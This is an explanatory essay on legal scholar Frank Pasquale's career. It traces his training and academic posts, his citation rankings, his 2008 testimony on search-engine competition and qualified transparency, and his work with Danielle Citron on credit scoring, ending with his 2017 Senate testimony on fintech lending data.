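# Frank Pasquale: from health and information law to AI accountability

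## Education, university posts and professional standing

Frank Pasquale is an American legal scholar who writes about the law of artificial intelligence (AI), health data and the internet. He is a professor at Cornell Law School and at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in New York City. People who write about AI regulation know him mostly for his books *The Black Box Society* (2015), on companies that score and rank people by secret methods, and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), on AI in professional work.

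Pasquale is particularly associated with algorithmic accountability, the demand that those who build or use automated decision systems be able to explain them, answer for them and correct their errors. On this view, a bank that lets software reject loan applicants would have to tell them why, take responsibility for the decision, and correct it if the software had relied on a false record.

It is harder to say how large a part Pasquale played in spreading the idea. Brooklyn Law School's *Law School Welcomes New Faculty Members* (2020) introduced him as one of the leaders of a global movement for algorithmic accountability. Nearly the same phrase appears in the American Law Institute's member profile, *Frank A. Pasquale*. Shared wording like this usually comes from a biography the scholar supplied, so it is weak evidence. The profile also mentions that he co-organized a conference on the subject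 in 2016, which is more solid. The best evidence is the citation counts that other law professors have compiled, though these need to be read with some care.

### Training

Pasquale came to law from political theory. He earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1996 in social studies, a program in social and political thought. *Socially Critical*, Zheng's profile of him that year in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, described his interest in two living philosophers, Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor. Habermas, a German, was known for his theory of the public sphere, the space in which citizens argue about common affairs and form opinions. Pasquale credited him with clearly expressing intuitions Pasquale already had about "what had gone wrong with the American public sphere." But he valued Habermas's social theory more than his philosophical conclusions, and thought Taylor, a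 Canadian, a much more interesting philosopher. He singled out Taylor's *The Ethics of Authenticity* for its account of the obstacles to making daily life more democratic.

His honors thesis, "Participation as Deliberation: Reconceiving Justification for Campaign Finance Reform," criticized the case for limiting political spending made by John Rawls, the leading American political philosopher of the time. Rawls had argued that equal political liberties lose their worth if wealth decides who has influence. Pasquale proposed other reasons for reform, which, judging from the title, concerned the quality of public deliberation as well as equal shares of influence. An undergraduate thesis is limited evidence of a lasting interest, but he used similar vocabulary in 2017, when, according to the American Law Institute profile, he gave a keynote address on "the automated public sphere" at the German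 conference re:publica.

In December 1995 Pasquale won a Marshall Scholarship, a British government award that pays for two years of study at a British university. Schoenberger reported in *Britain Awards Marshall Winners* that four of Harvard's 37 nominees succeeded that year. Pasquale used the scholarship to take an MPhil in politics at Oxford, which he finished in 1998, and then earned his law degree at Yale Law School in 2001.

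At Yale, Pasquale was more interested in technology and intellectual property (patents, copyrights and trademarks) than in health law, according to *Law & Health Care Program Welcomes Professor Frank Pasquale* (2013), a newsletter article from the University of Maryland Carey School of Law. The article traces his gradual move toward medicine to one student paper, "Two Concepts of Immortality," which the *Yale Journal of Law & the Humanities* later published. In it he wrote about stem cells and the prospect of replacing or regenerating human tissue. He asked what such treatments, and people's fear of them, imply about being human, and mostly set aside how to regulate them.

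### Practice and the first teaching post

*Introducing Frank Pasquale*, a biographical note for an online symposium held early in his teaching career, lists three short jobs he held around the end of his studies. He clerked for Judge Kermit Lipez of the United States Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and much of New England. (A clerk researches the law for a judge and helps to draft opinions.) He held a fellowship in Lima at the Institute for the Defense of Competition and Protection of Intellectual Property, a Peruvian agency. He also practiced at the law firm Arnold & Porter, where his work included litigation over intellectual property and antitrust, the law that restrains monopolies.

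According to the Maryland newsletter, Pasquale also spent part of his two years at the firm helping drug companies prepare filings to persuade Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, to pay for their new products. This was his practical introduction to health law, and he was working on the industry's side. A scholar who has only read about reimbursement rules may not see how much money depends on an administrative filing that hardly anyone outside the industry reads.

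While still at the firm, Pasquale wrote "Toward an Ecology of Intellectual Property," in which he drew on environmental economics to examine the value of copyright's commons, the stock of material that anyone may use. The article got him his first teaching job, at Seton Hall University's law school in New Jersey, in 2004. The school wanted an intellectual property scholar, but several of its health law teachers were on leave, and Pasquale agreed to cover their courses. He liked the material and began to publish on health law as well.

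### University posts

He has since held posts at four law schools. At three of them he has held a chaired professorship, a senior named post that usually has its own endowment.

| Period | School | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | Seton Hall University School of Law | Schering-Plough Professor in Health Care Regulation and Enforcement, from 2010 |
| 2013–2020 | University of Maryland Carey School of Law | Piper & Marbury Professor of Law, in the later years |
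| 2020–2023 | Brooklyn Law School | Forchelli chair |
| 2023– | Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School | Professor of Law |

Pasquale had come far in the six years before he received his first chair. By then he was also associate director of Seton Hall's center for health and pharmaceutical law and edited its blog on health reform. Seton Hall Law School's *Congratulations to SHU Law Professor Frank Pasquale* (2010) put the endowment at $2.5 million and named the donors as the drug maker Schering-Plough and its foundation. It said he would write on subjects including Food and Drug Administration law and innovation in drugs and devices, which were the donor's own line of business. Such endowments are common in American universities, and the announcement listed no conditions on the money, but its source may interest readers of his later criticism of corporate power.

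Maryland recruited Pasquale in 2013 together with James Grimmelmann, a scholar of internet law who was then at New York Law School. In *Transitions* (2013), a post on his blog, Laboratorium, Grimmelmann called Pasquale a "good friend and sparring partner" and credited both moves to Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar already on the Maryland faculty. The Faculty Lounge's *Law School Hiring* (2013), a running list of professors changing schools, includes both men under Maryland. Pasquale started teaching there that autumn. Maryland presented him as a health lawyer, welcoming him in a front-page article in its health care program's newsletter.

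The date of his Maryland chair is less certain. A faculty news page that Maryland Carey Law published in 2018 lists several of his colleagues under their named chairs but him only as "professor of law," while in 2020 Brooklyn Law School gave the Piper & Marbury title as his previous post. He most likely received it between those dates. *Frank Pasquale*, a profile from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where he is a research associate, confirms both the Maryland chair and the Seton Hall one. He had already spent the autumn of 2019 at Brooklyn as a visitor when the school hired him. Its announcement described him first as an expert on AI, algorithms and machine learning and put health law further down among the fields he had worked in, reversing the order in the announcement seven years earlier.

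Besides that term in Brooklyn, he has been a visiting professor at Yale and Cardozo law schools and a visiting fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, at Cambridge's center for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities, and at National Taiwan University. He has also held looser affiliations alongside these posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Frank Pasquale*, written during his Brooklyn years, mentions fellowships at Yale's Information Society Project and at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI.

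### Professional standing

Some of his standing rests on his work for the profession. By 2013, before his first book came out, he had chaired the privacy and defamation section of the Association of American Law Schools and served on the executive board of its health law section. He co-founded an association for the study of political economy and law, which has held workshops since 2012. According to Singapore Management University's *Frank Pasquale*, he has written more than 80 articles and book chapters, is co-editor-in-chief of a Dutch-based journal on computational law, and is a member of an Australian research center on automated decision-making. He has also served on two federal advisory committees, one for health data and one for AI.

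The American Law Institute (2018) announced Frank Pasquale's election in July of that year, as one of 35 new members. The institute is a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors that drafts model codes for legislatures and Restatements, which are summaries of American law that courts often consult. The deans of the Harvard and Duke law schools and several sitting judges were elected in the same round. Election is a sign of regard from the profession at large, but it is weak evidence of his standing on AI in particular, since most of the institute's work is in older fields such as torts and contracts.

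Citation counts are a closer measure of professional standing. Boston University School of Law's *BU Law and Faculty Named Among the Most Cited* (2025) describes the best-known American count. Every three years, Gregory Sisk and colleagues at the University of St. Thomas update a database of citations to tenured professors at nearly 200 accredited law schools. Brian Leiter, a law professor at the University of Chicago, then uses law-journal citations from the previous five years to rank faculties and list the most-cited scholars in each specialty.

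For some years Leiter had no list for health law, so the health lawyers Hall and Cohen made one. *Most-Cited Health Law Scholars (with an update on multiple authors)* (Bill of Health, 2017) applied Leiter's method to the years 2010 to 2014 and added about two dozen people whom the database had missed because they taught at lower-ranked law schools or at schools of medicine and public health. Pasquale tied for sixth with 300 citations, and Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown led with 510.

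This is probably the source of the statement, still in his American Law Institute profile, that he is among the ten most-cited health law scholars in the country. The statement was true of that list, but Hall and Cohen classed people as health lawyers if roughly two-thirds of their recent citations were to health law, and then credited them with all their citations. Up to a third of Pasquale's 300 citations could therefore have been to his writing on search engines and privacy.

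Pasquale was missing from the main table in the next edition, Hall and Cohen (2018), *Most-Cited Health Law Scholars in WestLaw, 2013-2017*, although his count had risen to 400, enough for second place. The compilers moved him to a supplementary list of people who had a significant number of health law citations but not a plurality, meaning that other scholars cited them more for something else. The move was partly due to a change in method, as Hall and Cohen had raised the threshold to about three-quarters and said that they were now following Leiter more closely in judgment calls. But the higher threshold cannot explain all of it, because someone without a plurality in health law would also have failed the old two-thirds test. Either the earlier list had applied its test generously or the balance of his citations had shifted. *The Black Box Society* appeared in the middle of the second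 period, so a real shift is at least part of the answer.

Pasquale ranked third in Brian Leiter's 2021 list of the most cited law and technology faculty, which *Brian Leiter's Most Cited Law Faculty 2021 (Degree Background)* reproduces. He had 700 citations from 2016 to 2020, behind Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron. He was third again, with 790, in Leiter (2024), *10 most cited Law & Technology faculty in the U.S., 2019-2023 (CORRECTED)*. Citron, who had persuaded him to move to Maryland, now led with 1,330, and Solove had 1,070.

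Pasquale's third place depends on who counts as a technology scholar. Leiter's main list includes only people with about 75 percent of their citations in the field, judged from a sample. Jack Balkin, Mark Lemley and Lawrence Lessig, who work partly in the field, have more citations than Pasquale but are listed separately below the main list. Including them would put him sixth, but that would be unfair to him because many of their citations are to work on constitutional law or patents.

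Citation totals are also hard to compare between fields. Leiter (2024), in *top 50 law faculties in scholarly impact 2024*, calls citations only one measure of scholarly distinction and warns that counts vary by field. In Leiter (2024), *10 most-cited Health Law faculty in the U.S., 2019-2023 (CORRECTED)*, Gostin ranks first with 590 citations, 200 fewer than Pasquale had in third place among the technology scholars. Pasquale does not appear on the health law list or in its short supplement of people who work partly in the field.

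All of these counts cover only law journals. Scott Burris, a health law professor at Temple University, used Google Scholar, which also includes books, reports and journals in other disciplines. In *Yet Another Look at Health Law Citations* (2021), he counted 6,069 citations to Pasquale since 2016, which would have placed him fifth among the health lawyers. Burris had ranked Pasquale fourth in an earlier version but left him out of this one because most of Pasquale's recent and most-cited publications were in technology policy. The Google Scholar figure includes duplicates and covers some additional months, but it is more than eight times the 700 citations in Leiter's 2021 list. The gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the people who cite Pasquale are not writing in American law reviews.

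## Search engines and health care: the work at Seton Hall

Pasquale taught and wrote about both health care and the internet in his early years at Seton Hall, although his chairs and job announcements suggest a health lawyer who later turned to AI. He had published an article on rankings by 2006, and he testified to Congress about Google in July 2008, two years before he took his chair in health care regulation. In his written testimony, *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles for Competition Policy Online* (2008), he described his background as intellectual property, administrative law and antitrust, and did not mention health law.

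Parts of the testimony came from an article Pasquale had written with Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas. In the draft, *Federal Search Commission* (2007), Pasquale and Bracha argued that the law should place some limits on how search engines can manipulate their results, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows such limits. The second argument mattered because Google had defended a disputed ranking in a 2003 lawsuit by calling its rankings protected opinion. The *Cornell Law Review* published the final version (Bracha and Pasquale, 2008) in the year of the hearing.

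### The hearing on Google and Yahoo

On June 12, 2008, Google and Yahoo announced that Yahoo could show ads supplied by Google beside its own search results in the United States and Canada. Yahoo would keep its search engine and choose how many of Google's ads to use. Google had about 70 percent of search advertising and Yahoo about 20 percent, according to figures in the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Competition on the Internet* (2008). Microsoft, which had spent months trying to buy Yahoo, had less than 10 percent. On July 15, a House antitrust task force heard from lawyers for the three companies, an advertising executive, the owner of a home improvement website, and Pasquale, the only academic.

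Pasquale had doubts about the deal itself. Yahoo was free to sign similar agreements with others, but he thought no other buyer could afford to pay as much as Google. Google dropped the agreement that November, after the Justice Department said it would sue to block it.

His main argument did not depend on the deal, however. He suspected that search tended toward a single dominant company whatever the antitrust authorities did. If so, he argued, regulators should spend less effort promoting competition and more making sure that the dominant company treated advertisers, websites and users fairly.

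### Why he thought competition would not be enough

Pasquale began with the value of a high ranking. Visits to a website fall steeply with its position in the search results, starting with second place, and appearing on a later page is almost as bad as not being listed. Only one site can be first, so one site can rise only if another falls. A search engine that manipulates its rankings can therefore keep a new business from reaching customers, however good its product is. This also hurts buyers, who compare prices and products using the information they find.

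The usual answer was that users would leave a search engine that gave them bad results. Pasquale replied that they would have few places to go, because new search engines faced four barriers:

- **Secret algorithms.** A patent holder must publish the invention and eventually loses the exclusive right to it. A search company can keep its ranking method as a trade secret, valuable information that the law protects while its owner keeps it confidential, so competitors may never be able to copy it.
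- **Learning from queries.** Each search helps a company improve its results, so the company with the most users improves fastest and attracts still more users.
- **Licensing costs.** If owners of books, videos and other material can charge for the right to index it, only the richest companies will be able to build a complete index.
- **Habit.** People keep using the search engine they know, and personalized search makes leaving harder because the service has already adapted to them.

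He was least sure of the last one, and said that nobody had yet measured how hard it was for people to switch.

He also doubted that users would notice anything wrong. Someone who searches for Coca-Cola's website and gets Pepsi's knows the result is bad, but someone looking for large men's shoes, or for information on a political question, often has no right answer in mind. Economists call such a product a credence good, one whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after using it. Pasquale's political example was net neutrality, the principle that phone and cable companies should treat all internet traffic alike. A Google search for the term mostly brought up organizations that, like Google, supported it. This might have been because most internet users agreed with them, or because the ranking formula favored university sites, but a user had no way to tell whether Google's own position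 had influenced the results.

Pasquale saw a commercial version of the same problem in YouTube, which Google had recently bought. Google might give YouTube's videos a higher authority score than those on competing sites, perhaps through an objective rule such as passing its own high score on to its new subsidiary. Users would then see YouTube at the top and assume that Google's business interests had nothing to do with it. Pasquale conceded that an honest ranking might look the same, but he objected that nobody outside the company could check whether the ranking was honest.

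Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, was much more optimistic. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of David Drummond* (2008), he said that competition and choice were "only a click away." He pointed to thousands of companies selling online advertising and to heavy investment by Microsoft and others. At the hearing he added that Google's advertising system was only four years old, and that Google had itself overtaken larger companies. Pasquale accepted that Google had displaced earlier leaders, but thought the cost of indexing the whole internet had since made it unlikely that someone in a garage could do the same to Google.

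Pasquale had less evidence of actual wrongdoing. He told the task force about 2bigfeet.com, a shoe store that had been the first result in searches for large men's shoes until it suddenly disappeared from Google. He said one possible explanation was that a search company gains by shuffling its unpaid results, because businesses that lose their place must then buy ads. But a site can fall in the rankings for many reasons, and he offered no evidence for this one.

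Eric Goldman, a law professor who strongly opposed regulating search rankings, had already criticized Pasquale's article with Bracha on related grounds. In *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, he objected mainly to its focus on search companies deliberately suppressing a particular website by hand. The shoe store example is open to this objection, but the YouTube example is stronger because a general rule applied automatically could favor Google's own business without anyone singling out a competitor.

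### Showing the algorithm to a few people

Pasquale proposed qualified transparency, under which a company discloses a secret system to regulators or other trusted reviewers but not to the public. He did not want Google to publish its algorithm.

Pasquale explained the reason by imagining a complaint from a competing video site that YouTube always filled the first thirty results. Google might answer that YouTube's videos had more comments and got more clicks. If Google had to say so publicly, rival sites could buy fake comments and clicks to raise their own rankings. But Google might also be favoring YouTube because the site filtered out material that infringed copyright, or pushing down companies that had sued Google. In those cases, he worried less about gaming than about private companies making their own copyright rules through search rankings. A reviewer bound to secrecy could hear all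 these answers and judge whether they were legitimate.

Representative Ric Keller of Florida asked why any company should have to reveal its trade secrets. Pasquale said that in general it should not, but that someone should sometimes be able to "look under the hood." He favored a committee of engineers, lawyers and policy experts inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition agency, and credited the idea to another writer on search. As a precedent he mentioned the FISA court, which reviews government surveillance requests in secret. (The official transcript has him calling it the "Pfizer court" at one point.)

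Drummond said he was puzzled by this, because people had sued Google many times and could demand the relevant documents, while a judge's protective order limited who saw the trade secrets. Pasquale had also written that a judge found such an order adequate to protect Google's secrets when the government asked for information about its searches. The two men agreed that outsiders could examine the algorithm safely, but disagreed about whether lawsuits were enough. Lawsuits work for a company that already has a claim and can afford to pursue it, but a small website that drops in the rankings may not know whether it has grounds to sue. Pasquale also argued that one expert body would be less likely to leak secrets than courts all over the country.

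Google wanted the law to stop phone and cable companies from favoring some websites over others. Pasquale's second remedy was for dominant search companies to accept similar duties. He compared these to the duties of a common carrier, a business such as a railway or telephone company that must serve all customers on fair terms. He had already quoted a radio host's railway comparison in *Congress Investigates Google-Yahoo Deal*, on the blog Madisonian, and promised to take it further.

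In practice, a dominant search company would have to give others access to its index without discrimination and submit to checks that nobody was secretly paying for better placement. It would also have to let some trademark owners attach a note to search results that had unfairly ranked them low. The analogy is imperfect because a railway can carry every customer's freight on equal terms, but a search engine has to rank some sites above others to be useful. Fair treatment in search therefore needs a standard for legitimate reasons to rank one site higher, and his testimony left much of that standard to the reviewers.

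Pasquale's long-term goal was a Federal Search Commission, modeled on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone service. He thought antitrust law had become too narrow to address search's effects on privacy and public debate. But he recognized that Congress wanted something it could do sooner, so he spent most of his testimony on the smaller measures.

Pasquale also used the phrase "black box society" in the testimony, seven years before it became the title of his book. He meant a society in which private companies can withhold information even when the public has a strong interest in it. His examples included credit scores and the complex mortgage investments then causing turmoil in financial markets, so he already saw search as one case of a wider problem.

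After the hearing, Pasquale developed these ideas in *Beyond Innovation and Competition* (2010), which argued for qualified transparency across internet intermediaries, the companies that connect people with what they look for online. Congress did not create a search commission, and the FTC did not act on search bias. In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* (2013), he criticized the FTC for failing to explain why it had not acted.

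### The search monopoly case

The best test of his economic argument came much later. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled for them in August 2024 after a ten-week trial. Mehta (2025) recalled in *United States v. Google LLC* that he had found Google was a monopolist and had "acted as one to maintain its monopoly." The case centered on Google's payments to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, which made it the default search engine on their products.

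Mehta's findings strongly support Pasquale's account of the second barrier, learning from queries. Mehta found that user data improves a search engine at every stage, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The brief is one side's account of the ruling, but it cites the opinion closely. For example, Google trained part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect.

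Pasquale was partly right about habit. The court found that people can change their search engine but rarely do, which undercuts Google's claim that competitors were a click away. But Pasquale had stressed familiarity and personalization, while Mehta put more weight on preset defaults. Many users did not know that they had a default or could change it.

The other two barriers, secret algorithms and the cost of licensing content, have less support. The Congressional Research Service (2024) included neither in its summary of the ruling, which listed the obstacles as capital costs, Google's control of distribution, brand recognition and scale. The case of Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, also suggests that secrecy was not decisive. Neeva raised the money, hired the people and built its own index and ranking model, but it closed within four years, in part because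 it could not get good distribution.

The largest gap in Pasquale's account is distribution. He expected Google's dominance to come mostly from the economics of search, and missed how much the company would pay to protect it. Google had been paying Apple to be the exclusive default search engine in its Safari browser since 2005, three years before the hearing, and by 2021 it was spending $26.3 billion a year on such agreements.

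He did better on advertising prices. Drummond had testified that advertisers set the prices themselves by bidding in auctions. Pasquale asked whether Google also set minimum bids, which he considered a form of price setting. Mehta later found that Google had several ways to affect an ad's final price and could raise prices profitably, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time.

The remedies only partly resemble what Pasquale wanted. Mehta ordered Google to end its exclusive agreements, share some of its data with competitors and supply them with search results and ads. Sharing data comes fairly close to the open access Pasquale asked for in 2008, but it is meant to help other companies compete, while qualified transparency was meant to let a neutral reviewer check whether rankings were fair. The case was not about whether Google rigged its rankings, so it cannot settle whether his reviewers were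 needed. The case does weaken his claim that antitrust law could not cope with search, although the ruling came sixteen years after his testimony.

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It argues that it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine for their users, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government and the states argue that the remedies are too weak. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, as Bloomberg Law noted in *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026), and let it keep paying to be the default search engine if the agreements are not exclusive. The government wants the appeals court to ban those payments. Both sides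 asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, and the court had not ruled by early December.

### Access to care and health data

Pasquale's health research dealt with some of the same problems. According to his American Law Institute profile, he wrote three articles on tiered access to care, in which some patients get better or faster treatment than others, and proposed reforms. In retainer medicine, for example, patients pay a doctor's practice a fee for better access, such as longer visits or quicker appointments. A doctor who reserves time for them has less for everyone else, just as a website that rises to the top of search results pushes another down. In both cases a private business decides who comes first, and money may influence the order.

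The unfairness in retainer care is visible. Patients who pay a retainer know what they are buying, and those who cannot afford one usually know why they are waiting, so disclosure would do little to reduce the unfairness. Pasquale's first complaint about search, by contrast, was that nobody could see whether it was unfair.

Pasquale brought the two subjects closer together in the privacy section of his 2008 testimony. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Robert Frank had studied health and safety rules in a society where people compete for position. Someone who accepts a more dangerous job for higher pay can outbid a more cautious neighbor for a good house. If everyone does this, all face more danger and nobody gets ahead. A rule that binds everyone avoids this. Pasquale applied the argument to personal data, arguing that people who give up their privacy for some advantage get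 ahead of those who refuse, so individual consent is a poor guide to what people would choose together. The same reasoning could support limits on paying for faster medical care, although he did not extend it that far in his testimony.

His work on health data had more to do with secrecy. According to the American Law Institute profile, it concerns the unintended effects that privacy, intellectual property and antitrust rules can have when they interact. For example, a privacy rule that protects patients may also give a company holding their records a reason not to share them with researchers or competitors. Publishing the records would harm the patients, but if nobody else can see them, the company's claims about its treatments or prices are hard to check. Qualified transparency suits this problem at least as well as it suits search, because here the secrecy protects patients as well as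 the company.

Pasquale also studied the private companies that act as intermediaries between the public and its health care, and how they influence government policy through technical matters such as budget and accounting rules. He had some experience of this from his Medicare work at Arnold & Porter. Unlike Google's algorithm, such rules are usually public, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to understanding them.

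## Credit scores and secret algorithms: the work at Maryland

Secrecy was a more obvious problem in consumer credit, which Pasquale took up soon after he moved to Maryland in 2013. A credit score is a number lenders use to predict how likely someone is to default on a debt. The company now called FICO devised a three-digit score in 1956, and its scores run from 300 to 850. A low score can mean a higher interest rate or no loan. Borrowers can find out their scores, but the formulas are trade secrets.

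Pasquale wrote about this with Danielle Citron, now his colleague. They had published an article on domestic intelligence agencies in 2011, and each brought an idea to the new one. Citron had argued for "technological due process," the principle that people judged by software should get an explanation and a way to challenge the result. She had developed it for government programs, where software had cut people's benefits without explanation. Pasquale's idea was qualified transparency, from his work on search engines. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) applied both ideas to private companies.

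They accepted that constitutional due process limits the government, not credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing. But they thought companies with so much influence over who can borrow should meet a similar standard, and that Congress should pass new laws where necessary.

### What was wrong with the scores

Their first complaint was that borrowers could not tell what would raise or lower their scores. The scoring companies published the rough weight of broad categories, such as how much of their available credit people use. But nobody outside the companies knew whether using 25 percent of a credit limit was better or worse than using 15 percent. A 2003 law made the bureaus disclose people's scores for a fee, along with four key factors. These factors explained little, since "Too many revolving accounts" was common even for people with high scores, and the bureaus did not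 have to say how much it had counted.

Citron and Pasquale also thought the scores were arbitrary. They cited a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 percent of people had scores at least 50 points apart at the three main bureaus. In 1995 the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, set 660 as the minimum for a prime loan, so someone with 690 at one bureau and 640 at another was a prime borrower by the first score and a subprime borrower by the second.

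The study is good evidence that scores were unreliable, but weaker evidence against the secret formulas. Lenders do not all report to every bureau, so the bureaus hold different records on the same person. When the bureaus later adopted a common scoring system, VantageScore, about 70 percent of the spread between their scores remained, according to a news report that Citron and Pasquale cite in a footnote. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from the records, which people already had a legal right to inspect and correct, and letting regulators see the formulas would not have removed it.

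The third charge was that scoring hurt some groups more than others. A formula might give low scores to people in migratory or low-paid service work. If most of those workers belonged to racial minorities, minority applicants would suffer most even though the formula did not mention race, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. Discrimination can also affect the data. People who earn less because of discrimination have more trouble paying their bills, and the software treats their late payments as neutral evidence of unreliability. A low score then brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

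Their most concrete example came from insurance. Allstate had settled a lawsuit alleging that its credit scoring discriminated against about five million Black and Hispanic customers. The settlement did not prove the claim, but it let the plaintiffs' experts criticize and refine Allstate's future scoring models, which was a small version of the outside review that Citron and Pasquale wanted.

Tal Zarsky, an Israeli law professor, responded in the same journal later that year with *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014). He concentrated on this third charge and argued that regulators need to know what kind of discrimination they are trying to stop before they choose a remedy. If a programmer deliberately uses a stand-in for race, an inspector may find it in the code. If the records are biased, the code may show no sign of it. And if a score predicts default accurately but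 still rejects more minority applicants, an inspector can measure the difference, but inspection alone cannot settle whether it is acceptable. Citron and Pasquale had described all three problems but relied on much the same inspection for each.

### Inspection, notice and a chance to object

They did not propose one rule for the whole business of scoring. They divided it into steps and asked for different protections at each.

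| Step | Protection |
|---|---|
| Gathering data | People may inspect and correct their data and learn where it came from, if the company has data on more than 2,000 people |
| Calculating the score | Calculations are public by default, with closed review where a trade secret deserves protection |
| Passing the score on | The company tells people when it sends their score to someone |
| Using the score | Scoring systems need a license and audits in sensitive areas such as employment, insurance and health care |

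Technical experts from the FTC would inspect the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, and would run invented cases through the software to look for bias. Most systems would have two audits a year, and the agency would report its findings. Citron and Pasquale doubted that Congress would pass the parts that needed legislation, but they thought the FTC could start with credit scores under its existing power over unfair business practices. The FTC's chair, Edith Ramirez, had already warned of "arbitrariness-by-algorithm," but the agency did not set up regular audits of credit scores.

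The main safeguard for the person scored was an audit trail, a permanent record of the inferences behind a score. Someone who wanted to contest a score could use the trail to find the mistake. If the company insisted on secrecy, a neutral expert could read it instead.

Citron and Pasquale also wanted people to be able to test how a decision would affect their credit scores. Suppose a woman has a bill 30 days overdue. She can pay it now with an expensive payday loan, or work overtime and pay it in 40 days. If being 60 days late would lower her score by 100 points, the loan may be worth taking, but if it would lower it by only five, she should probably wait. The bureaus might object that they cannot predict future scores because the formulas keep changing. Citron and Pasquale answered that the bureaus could at least run her choices through old versions of the software.

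Citron and Pasquale said that scoring formulas should ideally be public, since a good credit history is much harder to fake than the signals behind a website's search ranking. This was a bolder position on disclosure than Pasquale had taken on search. They conceded that some factors would lose their value if published. If everyone learned that four credit accounts was the ideal number, the people most desperate for a loan might be the most likely to make sure they had four. That is a reason to treat factors differently, because lenders lose nothing if borrowers respond to a published formula by paying their bills on time.

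### *The Black Box Society*

Pasquale's first book, *The Black Box Society* (2015), made credit scoring part of a larger argument. Its thesis is that companies know more and more about people's lives while people know very little about how companies use that knowledge, and that this secrecy helps the companies avoid responsibility. "Black box" can mean a recorder, like those in aircraft, or a system whose inputs and outputs can be seen but whose workings are hidden, and the title uses both senses. Phones, shops and websites record people, and the companies that use those records to judge them hide how they do it.

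The book covers reputation, search and finance. Reputation includes credit scores and the profiles that companies compile about consumers and workers. The search chapter returns to the concerns he raised in his 2008 testimony, and the finance chapter covers the models and complex investments behind that year's financial crisis. Two years after the book, he summarized one of its main arguments for the Senate Banking Committee: companies claim trade secrecy so aggressively that regulators and legislators cannot see the full range of risks (*Examining the Fintech Landscape*, 2017).

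Pasquale saw both secrecy and complexity as obstacles to understanding what companies do. Companies can keep information behind a locked door or a password, and the law can forbid people who know it to speak. Companies can also disclose a great deal in a form that nobody can follow, as some banks did with mortgage investments before the financial crisis. He therefore treated transparency as a step toward making systems intelligible, not an end in itself. He proposed qualified transparency, with rules on how much a company must reveal, to whom and how soon. He also wanted limits on what data companies may collect and use, stronger enforcement, and public alternatives to some private services.

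The communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford published one of the best-known criticisms of this kind of program, *Seeing without knowing* (2016). They argued that seeing inside a system does not by itself make anyone accountable for it. Disclosure changes nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. A company can also bury important facts under unimportant ones, and software that keeps learning may have changed by the time an inspector understands it. Ananny and Crawford recommended studying the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, not just the algorithm.

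This weakens the case for public disclosure more than the case for Pasquale's version, because he wanted to give the information to regulators who could act on it. But his plan assumes that those regulators have enough staff, skill and political support. It also leaves open what they should do about a system that works as its makers say and is still harmful.

He took up that problem in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), an essay for the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project. The first wave, as he described it, was about improving existing systems. Researchers showed, for example, that facial recognition made more mistakes with minority faces, and companies could respond by making it more accurate. The second wave was about whether such systems should be used at all and, if so, who should govern them. More accurate facial recognition may be worse for minorities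 if the police use it to watch them. Pasquale thought the two waves were largely complementary. Much of his earlier work belongs to the first, though he had put some second-wave questions to the Senate two years before the essay.

### The Senate hearing on financial technology

On September 12, 2017, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on financial technology (fintech), which includes online lending and mobile payments. The credit bureau Equifax had just revealed that hackers had taken data on 143 million Americans, so several senators were as interested in the bureaus as in the new companies. In his written testimony, *Exploring the Fintech Landscape*, Pasquale (2017) said his recent publications were about big data, AI and algorithms, a change from the fields he had listed for Congress in 2008.

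Many Americans have too short a credit history for a normal score, and fintech lenders hoped to judge them by other information. Pasquale did not object to the use of rent and utility payments. He worried about what he called fringe data, such as how someone fills in an online form, the contents of a phone, or political activity on Twitter, which lenders in India had reportedly counted against applicants. He said he was not accusing any American company of doing this.

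Eric Turner, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, was more optimistic. In written answers to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that lenders had considered social media data but never adopted it, and that many had stopped judging applicants by the college they attended. He also cited Federal Reserve research that found alternative data helped people with thin or inaccurate credit records borrow. His evidence is a fair answer to the more alarming examples, though it depends partly on lenders continuing to avoid such practices.

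#### Marriage counseling as a credit signal

In Pasquale's best example, at least one American credit card company had paid attention to whether its customers went to marriage counseling. Couples in counseling are more likely to divorce than other couples, and divorce often leads to money trouble and missed payments. A lender can therefore treat a counselor's bill as a warning and cut the customer's credit. The correlation is enough to make this profitable, even if counseling does not cause the missed payments.

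If the lender keeps the practice secret, customers do not know about something that affects their credit. If it discloses the practice, some couples may protect their credit by avoiding counseling that could have saved their marriage. Transparency therefore cannot solve the problem, and the better remedy is to stop lenders from using the information at all.

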